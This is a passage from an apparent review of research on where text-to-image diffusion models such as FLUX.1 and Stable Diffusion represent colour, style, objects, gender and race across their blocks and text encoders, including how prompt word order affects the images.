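Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for a wider range of content in three transformers. PixArt-Alpha has 28 blocks and SANA has 10, and both use cross-attention. FLUX.1 has 57 and uses joint attention. Instead of trying every window of blocks, they ranked the blocks by a quantity called attention contribution. For text token $j$ and image position $i$ it is

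$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_h a^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j\, W^h_o \Big\rVert_2,$$

where $a$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v$ is the token's value and $W_o$ is the matrix that transforms the head's output. This is an improvement on the attention weight alone. A word whose value is zero has an attention contribution of zero, however large its weight.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate pictures from prompts that name the target, such as "the Batman walking through a desert".
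2. Average the contribution of the target's tokens in each block over image positions, prompts and starting noise.
3. Select the $K$ blocks with the highest averages.
4. Generate the pictures again, giving those blocks the text from a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert".

The targets were 1,108 artists, 50 kinds of sensitive content, 40 animals, 31 copyrighted characters, 30 celebrities and 20 landmarks. Colour was not among the categories. The team used a vision-language model to check whether the target was still in the picture, and used CSD, a measure of style similarity, for the artists.

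The information was mostly in a narrow set of blocks in SANA but more spread out in PixArt-Alpha. In FLUX.1, the neutral text removed characters, landmarks and celebrities much more effectively than animals. For characters, replacing the text in just two blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score. This result may overstate how concentrated the information is, because neutral text inserted at one block also carries into later blocks.

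PixArt-Alpha doesn't have this problem, because each of its cross-attention layers receives the text separately. Intervening on four blocks was enough to remove the styles of about 80 per cent of the artists. Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about 12. Zarei and colleagues suggest that abstract, simple styles depend on fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. Their examples fit this, but they reached the general claim by asking GPT-4o to find a pattern in groups of named artists, which is weak evidence. The variation between artists is better supported and agrees with LocoGen's finding that the styles of Van Gogh and Monet depend on different layers of DeepFloyd.

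The ranking finds good blocks quickly, though not always the best ones. For comparison, the team tested all 28 sets of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-Alpha, counting the last block as adjacent to the first. The best set lowered the style score from 0.848 to 0.767, while the six top-ranked blocks lowered it to 0.778. The ranking was about 28 times faster. It doesn't determine how many blocks a target needs, so researchers still have to try different values of $K$ and inspect the images.

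Zarei and colleagues then edited PixArt-Alpha by training only the selected blocks. They trained nine of its 28 blocks to teach it a particular subject, such as someone's dog, from a few photographs. Compared with a model trained on all its blocks, the edited model followed new prompts better and its pictures of other dogs changed less. To remove the styles of 30 artists, they trained five blocks. This removed the styles about as well as full training and did less damage to other content. It also ran 15 to 20 per cent faster and used about 30 per cent less memory. But they compared these edits only with training the whole model, so some of the benefit may come simply from changing fewer weights.

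### Colour, shape and position

In *TexTailor*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested colour, shape and spatial relations using 633 prompts and three joint-attention models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image. They changed one block at a time by skipping it, setting its text vectors to zero or doubling them. A vision-language model then answered questions about whether the picture matched the prompt.

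The effect of erasing the text varied from block to block, but it varied in the same way for colour, shape and position, which suggests that colour does not have its own blocks. Doubling the text also helped all three in the same range of blocks, so Li and colleagues used that range to improve them all. This raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's score on GenEval, a test of how accurately models follow prompts, from 66.4 to 71.6 per cent.

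The similar profiles are good evidence against sharp specialisation between whole blocks, but there could still be specialisation within a block, with one head handling colour and another shape. Component attribution in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and circuit tracing are better suited to examining that possibility. Erasing all the text also makes it hard to isolate the effect on colour, because it removes the object's name too, and a red car can't appear in an image that has lost the car.

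Li and colleagues conclude that earlier blocks establish the meaning of a picture and later ones refine its details. In FLUX.1, erasing the text did the most harm in the first 20 or so blocks. If text erased in one block stays erased in later blocks, the order of the blocks alone would partly explain this. In Qwen-Image, erasing the text did harm mainly in the first and last few blocks, so the pattern in FLUX.1 does not hold for every transformer.

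Layout does not seem to need one particular block either. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Breaking the Lock-in*, averaged the image vectors over all positions in block 5 of Stable Diffusion 3. This average was nearly the same for 100 different starting noises and made up 51.2 per cent of the signal's energy. They then reduced it during the first 15 to 20 per cent of generation:

$$\hat h = \alpha\mu + (h - \mu), \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1,$$

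where $h$ is an image vector and $\mu$ the average. The pictures took on more varied layouts and still matched their prompts about as well. This worked in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and SANA 1.5, whether Kwon and colleagues used a fixed block or picked one at random from a suitable group. The average is identical at every position, so it can't itself specify where anything goes. It appears to pull different pictures towards the same arrangement.

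### Blocks that the whole picture depends on

Some blocks matter for nearly everything. Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Flow*, generated pictures from 64 varied prompts, then skipped one block at a time and generated them again. They measured each block's importance, or vitality, as

$$\text{vitality}(\ell) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{s,p} d\big(M_{\text{full}}(s,p),\, M_{-\ell}(s,p)\big),$$

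where $k$ is the number of pictures and $d$ is the similarity between the pictures made with and without block $\ell$, from the same prompt $p$ and starting noise $s$. If the average similarity is 0.8, the vitality is 0.2. Blocks above a threshold count as vital.

The ten vital blocks of FLUX.1-dev are spread across its whole depth. Without block 0, the model produced only noise. Skipping block 18 changed the overall structure and the subject's identity, and skipping block 56 changed texture and fine detail. Skipping block 5 or 52 made little difference. In the supplement to the 2025 conference version, Avrahami and colleagues repeated the ranking with four similarity measures, and eight of the ten blocks were vital under all four.

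A vital block is not necessarily where the model represents an attribute. If skipping block 18 produces a different person in a different pose, the colour of their coat may also change, and the test can't separate the two effects. The vital blocks are still useful for editing. Copying image keys and values from an original picture into only these blocks let the researchers add an object and keep most of the scene. Copying into all the blocks mostly reproduced the original despite the new prompt, and copying into only the non-vital blocks preserved the original much less well.

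### Stereotypes in pictures of occupations

FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 tend to draw people of one gender and race when the prompt requests a photo of the face of someone in a given occupation without specifying either attribute. To find which blocks affect these attributes, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, used pairs of prompts that named the same occupation but a different gender or race. They copied one block's image vectors from the second prompt's run into the first prompt's run, during early denoising only, and measured how closely the resulting image resembled the one from the second prompt. A few blocks, which they call hubs, had much more effect than the rest.

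The comparison with the vital blocks is instructive:

| | Stable Diffusion 3 (24 blocks) | FLUX.1-dev (57 blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| Vital blocks | 0, 7, 8, 9 | 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54, 56 |
| Hubs for gender and race | 0, 1, 3, 19, 21, 22 | 2, 18, 26, 54 |

Three of the four hubs in FLUX.1 are among its ten vital blocks. Four blocks chosen at random would include at least three vital ones only about 1.5 per cent of the time. The overlap may mean that these hubs affect pictures in general, not just gender and race. Chen and colleagues' score can't rule this out, because it rises with any resemblance to the second picture, including its pose or background. In Stable Diffusion 3, block 0 is the only hub that is also vital. Blocks 1 and 21 are hubs too, but Avrahami and colleagues found that skipping either one changed the picture only modestly.

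Chen and colleagues assign the hubs different roles based on attention. In FLUX.1, image positions attended most to the attribute word at block 18, the last double-stream block. In Stable Diffusion 3, they did so at block 3. Attention between image positions was spread widely at the earliest hubs, which the team links to overall structure, and again at late hubs, which it links to spreading the attribute across the picture. Block 26 of FLUX.1 showed little attention of either kind, so the team could not explain its role this way. They suggest that feed-forward layers in the blocks after it process the attribute, which then reaches the whole picture at the late hub.

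They also learned a steering vector for each hub and added it to the image vectors during early denoising. Their fairness score is 1 when all groups appear equally often and 0 when only one appears. For gender in FLUX.1 it rose from 0.08, which corresponds to a split of about 96 to 4, to 0.60, or 70 to 30. The match between picture and prompt hardly changed. In Stable Diffusion 3, they compared the hubs with other blocks:

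| Blocks steered | Fairness, gender | Fairness, race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Lowest-ranked | 0.303 | 0.290 |
| Random | 0.430 | 0.506 |
| Hubs | 0.597 | 0.656 |

Hub blocks gave the most improvement, but random blocks gave about two-thirds as much. Control over gender and race is therefore somewhat concentrated, but much less so than control over lettering.

All text replacement in joint-attention models is harder to interpret because text vectors saved from another run may carry some information about that run's image. In another experiment, the prompt named only an occupation, and its text vectors soon became more like those of a prompt with the stereotyped attribute than those of a prompt with the opposite one. Steering only the image vectors reversed this shift, so the developing image must have influenced the text vectors. In the lettering experiments this influence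 was evidently small, because the scene did not follow the saved text.

### Comparing U-Nets and transformers

The most general result is that a small part of the network controls lettering, which holds for two U-Nets and a transformer with three different combinations of text encoders. Blocks also differ greatly in importance in every transformer tested, but the positions of the important ones don't carry over from one model to another. For example, gender and race depend on blocks at different depths in Stable Diffusion 3 than in FLUX.1.

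Diffusion transformers lack the coarse and fine grids of U-Nets, but attributes can still be localised to particular layers. Layers can specialise through training even when they share a grid size. In the U-Net of Stable Diffusion XL, the lettering layers are in the sixth inner block, immediately after the block that earlier studies linked to colour and style, and both blocks work at the same resolution.

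The separation of colour from object is the U-Net result with the least support in transformers. Li and colleagues found similar profiles, which count against it, but they erased or amplified the whole prompt, whereas Voynov and colleagues got their red lizard by giving different layers conflicting prompts. The closest equivalent to Voynov and colleagues' test in Stable Diffusion 3 would be to run "green lizard" and "red cube" separately, then insert the text keys and values from the "red cube" run into a range of blocks in the "green lizard" run. Staniszewski and colleagues' method already allows this. If some range of blocks changed the lizard into a cube but left it green, colour and object would be separable by depth in a transformer too.

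## What the text encoder passes on

The layer experiments described so far all started from the text encoder's finished vectors. If the encoder has already combined "red" with "cat" in those vectors, searching the denoising network won't reveal the layer that combines them. CLIP and T5 differ in how much they determine at this stage, and researchers disagree about how much of the encoder's work the newest image networks use.

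### Pictures from unfinished text

Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, stopped the text encoder partway and had the diffusion model draw from the vectors as they stood. For encoder layer $l$, the picture is

$$I_l = \text{Diff}\big(\text{ln}_f(\mathbf{h}^l)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{h}^l$ is the full set of token vectors after that layer, padding included, $\text{ln}_f$ is the encoder's own final normalisation step, and Diff is the ordinary denoising process. The method needs no extra training, because every part of it comes from the existing model.

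The team applied it to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a CLIP encoder, and DeepFloyd IF, which uses T5. They generated images from every fourth layer of the encoder, with four random starting points per prompt. Human annotators and GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, then answered about 66,000 questions about the images, such as whether there was a dog and whether it was red. The main results cover only prompts for which the full encoder led to correct images every time, so they describe how a successful encoding builds up.

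In DeepFloyd, simpler prompts came out right at earlier layers:

| Prompt | Layers at which the picture becomes correct | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 4–16 | "a cow", by layer 8 |
| One object with a colour | 16–20 | "a yellow dolphin", at layer 16 |
| Two objects, each with a colour | 20–24 | "a pink snail and an orange donut", at layer 24 |

When a prompt described two coloured objects, images generated from early layers often contained both colours, but on the wrong things. One early image had a raccoon, a rocket and areas of pink and blue, but the rocket turned blue only at the final layer. "A cake on a cloud" produced a cake decorated with a cloud at layer 8, clouds as frosting at layer 20, and a cake on a cloud only at the final layer. Toker and colleagues describe the early layers as a "bag of concepts" because the vectors already contain the concepts but not the relations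 between them.

These layer numbers are approximate. The denoising network was trained only on finished vectors, so an earlier layer might hold the right relation in a form the network can't use. Familiar concepts also tend to appear earlier. In a separate test, common animals such as the kangaroo appeared as early as layer 8, while rare ones mostly needed the top layers. Some of the yellow dolphin's delay may therefore come from the unusual combination rather than the colour word.

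CLIP and T5 build up their content differently. In Stable Diffusion's CLIP, the two objects appeared before the two colours. For rare animals, the pictures from T5 showed first some animal, then a mammal and then the right species, whereas the first meaningful picture from CLIP already looked much like the last. This fits the causal tracing results, which found one decisive early layer in CLIP but no single decisive layer in DeepFloyd's T5.

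CLIP and T5 also differed in which of two nouns appeared at an earlier layer. The team sorted photo captions by whether the head noun, the one the other depends on ("cake" in "a cake on a cloud"), came first or second in the caption, and sampled 40 of each. In CLIP, the noun that came first in the caption usually appeared at an earlier layer, by 58 to 24 per cent in one group and 55 to 28 in the other. In the remaining pairs, both nouns appeared at the same layer. In T5, the head noun appeared earlier more often, whatever its position in the caption, by 51 to 34 per cent and 52 to 36. The T5 margins are modest for samples of 40. The encoders also differ in training data as well as design, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

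### One token for a whole word

The text encoder's output may hold a word's meaning in only some of its tokens. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Follow the Flow*, using the fast version of FLUX.1, which gets its per-token vectors from T5. They encoded a prompt, kept one token's vector and replaced all the others with those from a padding-only prompt. A vision-language model then checked whether the resulting picture showed what the word refers to.

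T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", but only "lic" was enough by itself for FLUX.1 to draw a pelican. Across 3,891 words and fixed expressions from 1,053 prompts, at least one token was enough by itself in 89 per cent of cases. In most of the others, FLUX.1 could not draw the thing even from all its tokens. Among words and expressions with two or more tokens, 52 per cent of the tokens did not produce the thing named. Kaplan and colleagues then removed all of these tokens at once. Of the pictures that had matched their prompts, 98 per cent still did, and the error rate among the rest fell by 21 per cent.

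A researcher who measures attention to "pe" could therefore conclude that a layer uses no information about the pelican, when its positions are receiving information about the whole bird through "lic".

The same method can show whether one word in a prompt has changed how another is encoded. For a prompt with a pool next to a table, the team generated a picture from the "pool" vectors alone. As a control, they encoded "pool" without the rest of the prompt and generated a picture from that. If only the first picture had a table, information must have passed from "table" to "pool" inside the encoder. Only the first picture did, and it showed a pool table instead of a pool.

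Such leakage was uncommon, and in 89 per cent of cases the other words in the prompt had no visible influence. Where it occurred, replacing the affected vectors with ones encoded in isolation removed it in 85 per cent of cases. This is less mixing than Orgad and colleagues' result might suggest, since their roses stayed blue after the vector for "blue" was removed, but that result came from CLIP. The 89 per cent figure also covers pairs of all kinds, so it doesn't measure how often an adjective affects its own noun's vector, and a slight effect on a vector might not be visible in the picture.

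### Swapping the end marker

CLIP's end marker can draw on every word of the prompt. To find out how much the marker matters, Yi and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of prompts, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", and combined the words of one with the end marker of the other in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The model usually drew the object from the prompt that supplied the end marker. When the words were "a blue bird" and the marker came from "a brown chair", it drew a chair. The pictures still contained some information from the words, and the marker's advantage was clearest for shape. The marker had its effect early in denoising, while the overall shape was forming.

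The end markers' influence probably comes partly from their number. Stable Diffusion fills the unused positions with more end markers, and Yi and colleagues class every position as start marker, word or end marker. If their swap covered every end marker, it replaced 73 of the 77 vectors for "a blue bird", while only three of the 77 were word vectors. Even so, the result shows that the vector at "bird" does not determine the object alone. A method that looks for the object only at its own word would miss most of the influence in this model.

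### Yellow bananas and blue bananas

How easily the encoder attaches a colour to an object depends on both the colour and the object. *Magnet* (Zhuang, Hu and Gao, 2024) combined 60 familiar objects with seven colours and measured how far adding each colour moved the object's CLIP vector. For "chair", the distances were similar across colours. For "sheep", they differed greatly between "black" and "white", and for "apple", the distance for "blue" was unlike that for any other colour.

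Zhuang and colleagues use the term "attribute bias" for an object's tendency to favour some attributes over others. The bias was strongest for objects with a natural colour, as in "yellow banana" against "blue banana". The end marker's vector changed less from colour to colour than the object word's vector did. They suggest that this is because CLIP's training compares only the end marker with the image and never supervises the vectors for individual words.

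To see which vectors deliver the colour, they encoded each prompt with and without its colour word and mixed the results:

| Object's vector | End marker and padding | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| with colour | with colour | less realistic, more like a painting |
| without colour | with colour | less realistic, more like a painting |
| with colour | without colour | realistic, but loses an unusual colour |
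| without colour | without colour | realistic, but loses an unusual colour |

In the third row, the model did not draw a black sheep, even though the vector for "black" was still in place, as was a "sheep" vector that contained information from "black". The end marker and padding, which described an ordinary sheep, had more influence on the image. The evidence consists of example pictures, but it agrees with the marker swap by Yi and colleagues.

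Padding also seems to lose information the further it is from the end marker. More distant padding vectors resembled the end marker's vector less, and the drop was steeper for "blue apple" than for "red chair". In prompts with two objects, such as a bird and a car, the attention maps for the two words stayed apart, while the maps for the padding covered both objects. According to Zhuang and colleagues, this entanglement causes colours to end up on the wrong object.

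Their remedy leaves the padding alone and changes only the object's vector. Suppose the prompt has a blue banana and a yellow car. One vector, $v^{\text{pos}}$, is the change that "blue" makes to "banana" when the encoder reads the pair by itself, and another, $v^{\text{neg}}$, is the change that "yellow" makes. (In practice, the method averages each over five similar objects.) The new vector is

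$$\hat c = c + \alpha\,v^{\text{pos}} - \beta\,v^{\text{neg}}, \qquad \alpha = e^{0.6-\omega}, \quad \beta = 1-\omega^2,$$

where $\omega$ is the cosine similarity between the end marker and the last padding vector for "blue banana". If the padding has kept most of the content and $\omega = 0.9$, then $\alpha$ is 0.74 and $\beta$ is 0.19. If it has drifted and $\omega = 0.6$, they rise to 1 and 0.64, so the correction grows where the padding is least reliable.

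With the edit, human judges found the right attribute 74.0 per cent of the time on 240 prompts with two coloured objects, compared with 59.1 per cent for unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4. The share of objects that appeared rose only from 65.8 to 68.6 per cent. The edit doesn't change the denoising network or the vector for the colour word, so the improvement is good evidence that an object's own vector can carry its colour into the picture.

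### Does the model need the padding?

In a later study, *Padding Tone* (2025), Toker and several of the same colleagues examined padding and got a different result for some related models. They wrote 500 prompts in the style of an existing benchmark and generated ten images for each under several conditions. In one, they kept the word vectors and replaced the padding with clean padding, taken from a prompt with no words. In another, they kept the padding and replaced the word vectors.

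Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 made little or no use of the information the encoder had put in the padding. Their pictures matched the prompts as well as before when the padding was clean, and hardly better than pictures made without a prompt when the models received only the padding. The developers of all four models froze the encoders while training the image network. In two other models, whose developers trained the encoder for image generation, the padding did carry meaning. One of these uses the language model LLaMA, and its pictures matched the prompt better when made from the padding than when made from the words.

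This seems to contradict *Magnet*, where changing the end marker and padding made the sheep lose its colour. The models differ, since *Padding Tone* did not cover Stable Diffusion 1. The replacement padding also differed. Clean padding contains no information about sheep, while the padding in *Magnet* came from a prompt about a sheep of no stated colour, which in practice means a white one. Vectors that a model doesn't need may still override the words when they describe something else. *Magnet* also always changed the end marker together with the padding, so the marker may have caused much of the colour loss. Finally, CLIP scores are a poor measure of whether a colour is on the right object, so they could miss a small loss from clean padding.

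FLUX.1 adds a complication. Its padding is nearly empty when it leaves the encoder, but it does not stay that way in the denoising network. To test for this, the researchers replaced either the words or the padding with clean vectors before every attention block at every step. They used CLIP to compare the results with the original pictures and with the prompts:

| Vectors kept in FLUX.1 | Similarity to the original picture | Match to the prompt |
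|---|---|---|
| Words and padding | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Words only | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Padding only | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0.46 | 0.10 |

When a prompt described a raccoon asleep in a cosy living room, the padding alone produced a cosy-looking picture that did not match the prompt well. The words alone produced the right content but not the cosiness. The team concludes that the words carry the meaning and the padding carries additional visual information, much of it in the first fifth of the padding. A few example pictures are weak evidence for such a general division. If it holds, though, part of what people call style could enter a FLUX.1 picture through the padding, and a map of attention to the style word would not show that part.

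### Text vectors inside a transformer

FLUX.1's padding has been compared to registers, positions that a network uses to store information and recall it later. Some text tokens in joint-attention models have unusually large vectors, and *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) suggests that these too may be registers.

Other models wrap every prompt in a fixed template. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) separated the template's tokens from the prompt's. The template tokens held little information about the prompt when they left the encoder, but they came to dominate the attention between image and text in the denoising network. The study concludes that a prompt's meaning does not stay only in the tokens that first encoded it.

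Chen and colleagues' steering test indicated that the text vectors in these models also pick up information from the image. *On-the-fly Repulsion in the Contextual Space for Rich Diversity in Diffusion Transformers* (Dahary, Koren and colleagues, 2026) used this to get more variety from FLUX.1, which tends to produce similar images for the same prompt. The method generates several images at once and pushes their text vectors apart within the joint-attention blocks. This made the images more varied in content without reducing their quality, whereas pushing the image latents apart directly soon caused severe artefacts.

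Dahary and a partly different team returned to the subject in October 2026 with *Learning to Read the Contextual Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, which *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) cites. Contextual tokens are text vectors that have taken in some information from the image.

The encoder may not need to do much if the image network rewrites the text anyway. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that diffusion transformers commonly rely on the encoder's output only for merging a word's several tokens into one meaning and for the order of the words. T5's vector for "cat" may well contain "red", but on this account the image network determines which colour belongs to which object without depending on it.

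That is hard to reconcile with *Diffusion Lens*, where DeepFloyd gave objects their correct colours only when it used the output of T5's last layers. But DeepFloyd is a U-Net whose cross-attention layers cannot alter the text encoding, so it may depend more on an encoding that already links colours to objects. Much of this linking may have moved from the text encoder to the image network as the architecture changed.

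### What a layer receives from "cat"

The main consequence for localisation is that a layer can receive a colour without attending to the colour word. In the earlier example, the position on the cat's back has a weight of 0.73 on "red" and 0.27 on "cat". Suppose the first number in each value represents redness, and the layer takes nothing from "red", so that word's value is (0, 0). If the value for "cat" is (0, 10), the output is (0, 2.7), which contains no red. If the encoder has mixed "red" into "cat" and the value for "cat" is (3, 10), the output is (0.8, 2.7). All the redness now comes through "cat", so a map of attention to "red" is misleading about its source.

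Prompt replacement changes all of a layer's text vectors together, including the end marker and padding, so it also replaces any colour information hidden in them. It can identify a layer at which the text affects colour, but not the token that supplied the colour. In causal tracing, the noise reaches every vector that would have taken in information from the word. Deleting or editing a single vector after encoding is riskier because other vectors may still carry the colour, as LocoEdit's failure on DeepFloyd showed.

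However, all the cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 receive the same vectors, so mixing can't explain why the layers differ. In Voynov and colleagues' red lizard example, the vector for "lizard" could have carried green into L6–L8 without visible effect. The difference must come from what each layer's matrices extract from the vectors, or from what later layers do with the result.

Replacing vectors, as Kaplan and colleagues did for "pool", would help to separate these possibilities. A researcher could encode "cat" by itself and use that vector to replace the "cat" vector from "red cat" at a single layer. A second run could replace the end marker and padding vectors in the same way. Any loss of red in a run would suggest that the vectors replaced in that run had supplied it. The same test on "shed" could show whether the wooden shed in Tang and colleagues' study came from broad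 attention or from the encoder.

In a joint-attention transformer, the result would be harder to interpret, because the vector for "cat" may contain a colour from the partly denoised image. If the prompt was only "a photo of a cat", no word specified that colour, so finding it in the text vector would not show that the text had caused it.

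## Word order in the prompt

"Red cube" and "cube, red" describe the same picture, but a left-to-right encoder such as CLIP turns them into different vectors. Whether the picture also changes depends on whether the swapped words are two attributes ("red, shiny" and "shiny, red"), an attribute and its object, or two objects ("a cat and a dog"). There is good evidence that the order of objects matters, but much less evidence about colour and style words.

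### "Red cube" and "cube, red"

In CLIP's encoder, a token's vector can contain information only from that token and earlier ones. The two prompts therefore spread the colour differently:

| Vector | Possible content in "red cube" | Possible content in "cube, red" |
|---|---|---|
| "red" | red | cube, red |
| "cube" | red, cube | cube |
| End marker and padding | red, cube | cube, red |

In "cube, red", the vector for "cube" is the same as in the one-word prompt "cube", so it can't contain "red". The colour has to reach the image through the vector for "red", or through the end marker and padding. Zhuang and colleagues always put the colour first when they measured how far a colour word moves an object's vector; with the colour second, the distance would be zero.

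The cube may still be just as red, because the vector for "red" now contains information about the cube, so its key may match the cube's positions better than before. The end marker, which Yi and colleagues found to have a strong influence in Stable Diffusion 1.5, comes after both words in either order, so it can draw on both. In T5, each word can draw on the other in both prompts, so this particular difference disappears.

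Voynov and colleagues used both word orders in their attention prompts, which would have allowed a direct comparison, but they averaged the two into a single ratio per layer. Only their prompt replacement test included colour, and it used a single order, "red house, graffiti". In this order, the colour word could influence the vectors for both the object and the style, but the style word came last and so could not influence the vector of any other word. Both prompts in each pair followed this order, so order alone can't explain the differences between layers, but it may have affected how strongly each attribute appeared.

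Reversing the order would also help explain the wooden shed in the DAAM study, where the encoder may have mixed "wooden" into the later word "shed". It can't do that in "a clean shed with a wooden shovel in it", because "shed" comes before "wooden". If the shed still turned to wood, the vector for "shed" would not be the cause, although the vectors for the end marker and padding still could be.

### Two attribute words

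Xu, Hao and Han (2024), in *CusConcept*, argue that the order of attributes hardly matters. Their method takes one picture and learns separate tokens for the object and for attributes such as its colour or age. They tried the attribute tokens in different orders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and saw no significant effect on image quality. They attribute this to cross-attention, which they say treats all words equally.

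The output of a cross-attention layer doesn't depend on the order of the token vectors it receives, because the layer adds up weighted values, and a sum is the same in any order. Word order first matters in the CLIP text encoder, which adds a position code to each token and then computes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it. Shuffling the words in a prompt therefore changes the vectors that cross-attention receives, not just their order.

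The observation could be correct even though the explanation is incomplete. However, it is based on one figure of example images, and an image can keep its quality while one of its attributes weakens.

*Advancing Textual Prompt Learning with Anchored Attributes* (2024) tested attribute order in image classification rather than generation. Its classifier's combined score on familiar and new classes was 73.24 with shape before colour and 73.33 with colour before shape. Replacing both attributes with size and habitat gave 73.20. Since even changing the attributes barely affects the score, it would be a poor way to detect an effect of their order. CLIP classifiers also normally use only the vector for the end marker, which follows both words in either order, whereas an image generator receives all the vectors.

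### Reordering that changes the meaning

*Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing colour directly. Each of its 648 test items consists of an original sentence, a reordering that changes its meaning and another that keeps it. In a made-up example, reordering "a red cup and a blue plate" as "a blue cup and a red plate" changes the meaning, while "a blue plate and a red cup" keeps it.

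The team generated one image per sentence in each of 13 models. Multimodal language models then rated how well each image matched each sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an original sentence $T$ with image $I$ and a reordered sentence $T'$ with image $I'$, the change in the picture is

$$\gamma = |S(T,I') - S(T,I)| + |S(T',I') - S(T',I)|,$$

where $S$ is the rating. If each image scores 0.9 with its own sentence and 0.5 with the other, $\gamma$ is 0.8. A good model would have a high $\gamma$ when the meaning changes and a $\gamma$ near zero when it doesn't, so the final score is the difference between the two. These are some of the results with GPT-4o as the judge:

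| Model | $\gamma$, meaning changed | $\gamma$, meaning kept | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Ideogram 2 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Reordering the words of a prompt changed Stable Diffusion 1.5's images about as much when the meaning stayed the same as when it changed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these models respond to word order more than to meaning. Some of the change probably has other causes, though, because two images of the same sentence can also differ, and the ratings vary too. Some of the sentences that keep the meaning are also passive or slightly reworded. The final score is more informative because subtracting one $\gamma$ from the other removes much of this variation.

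The models handled colour best. Many scored above 0.4, compared with less than 0.1 in most other categories, such as height or direction. These models can evidently use the position of a colour word to assign the colour to the right object. Stable Diffusion XL scored only 0.08 for colour. Further training of its U-Net raised this to 0.18, while training its text encoders instead raised it to 0.13. Parts other than the text encoder therefore also limit how well a model uses word order.

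The benchmark doesn't show whether "cube, red" gives as red a cube as "red cube". A simple test would be to generate images from both word orders with the same starting noise, for many objects and colours, and have a vision-language model name each object's colour. Comparing "oil painting, red cat" with "red cat, oil painting" in the same way would test whether word order affects style.

### Two objects

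Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, studied prompts such as "a cat and a dog" in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They made 400 prompts from 17 animals, then reversed the order of the animals in each and used the same starting noise. They used an object detector to find both animals in each picture, and counted a mixture when the animals' outlines overlapped by more than 90 per cent. The detector's results matched human labels for 81 per cent of 400 images.

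| Picture contains | Animal A named first | Animal B named first |
|---|---|---|
| Both animals | 12.25% | 11.75% |
| A mixture, alone or with one of the animals | 20.25% | 18.75% |
| Only A | 46.00% | 21.75% |
| Only B | 20.00% | 47.00% |
| Neither | 1.50% | 0.75% |

When a prompt named two animals, the first was more than twice as likely to appear alone as the second. Swapping their order reversed the advantage, so the difference can't be due to some animals being easier to draw. For one ordering of three animals, the first appeared alone in about 25 per cent of pictures, the second in 14 per cent and the third in 5 per cent.

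Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage to CLIP's one-way mask, which lets "cat" influence the vector for "dog" but not the reverse. To test this, they removed some of the vectors by setting their attention weights in the U-Net to zero. They always kept the vectors for the start marker, end marker and padding.

| Word vectors that remain | Only first animal | Only second animal | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
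| All | 46.00% | 20.00% | 20.25% |
| None | 33.25% | 42.00% | 17.75% |
| "a cat" | 89.00% | 1.75% | 4.25% |
| "a dog" | 3.00% | 82.00% | 9.00% |

Without any word vectors, the second animal appeared alone slightly more often than the first. The end marker and padding therefore don't produce the first animal's advantage by themselves, although they carry enough information for the model to draw either animal. Mixtures were about twice as common when only "a dog" remained as when only "a cat" remained, which fits the idea that the vector for "dog" contains some "cat". This effect is limited, however, since only 3 per cent of the pictures showed a cat alone.

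A more direct test replaced the second animal's vector with one from a prompt that didn't mention the first, such as "a photo of a dog". "Dog" is the fifth token in both prompts, so its position stayed the same. The ratio of pictures with only the first animal to pictures with only the second fell from 2.30 to 1.45, so mixing in the encoder seems to account for much, but not all, of the first animal's advantage. The replacement also reduced the share of pictures with both animals from 12.25 to 7 per cent.

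The team's remedy adjusts the vectors more gently, making the two animals' vectors less alike while keeping each close to the vector that animal has when it is prompted alone. In a separate comparison, this reduced the ratio from 2.65 to 1.39 and slightly raised the share of pictures with both animals, from 14.5 to 15 per cent. Another method, SynGen, does not change the encoder and instead pushes the words' attention maps apart during denoising. It raised the share with both animals to 52 per cent. It also reversed the bias, giving a ratio of 0.62, so the denoising network can override an advantage that starts in the encoder.

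Other studies report similar effects in individual examples. In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (2023), replacing a word before an object's name with another noun sometimes made that noun dominate the picture, while replacing a word after the name left the original object in place. *M-VADER* (2022) describes a version of Stable Diffusion with a one-way encoder that also accepts pictures as prompts. Swapping the order of two pictures changed the background and the prominence of each element, so order can affect picture prompts as well as words.

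The order of phrases can also change the emphasis of a scene. *Semantic-Aware Caching for Efficient Image Generation in Edge Computing* (2025) reports that the prompt "the street, the rain, a car, parked" produced a picture dominated by the surroundings, while putting the car first made it the main element. With only two images per group of prompts, the comparison illustrates the effect but does not measure it.

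### A subject and its scene

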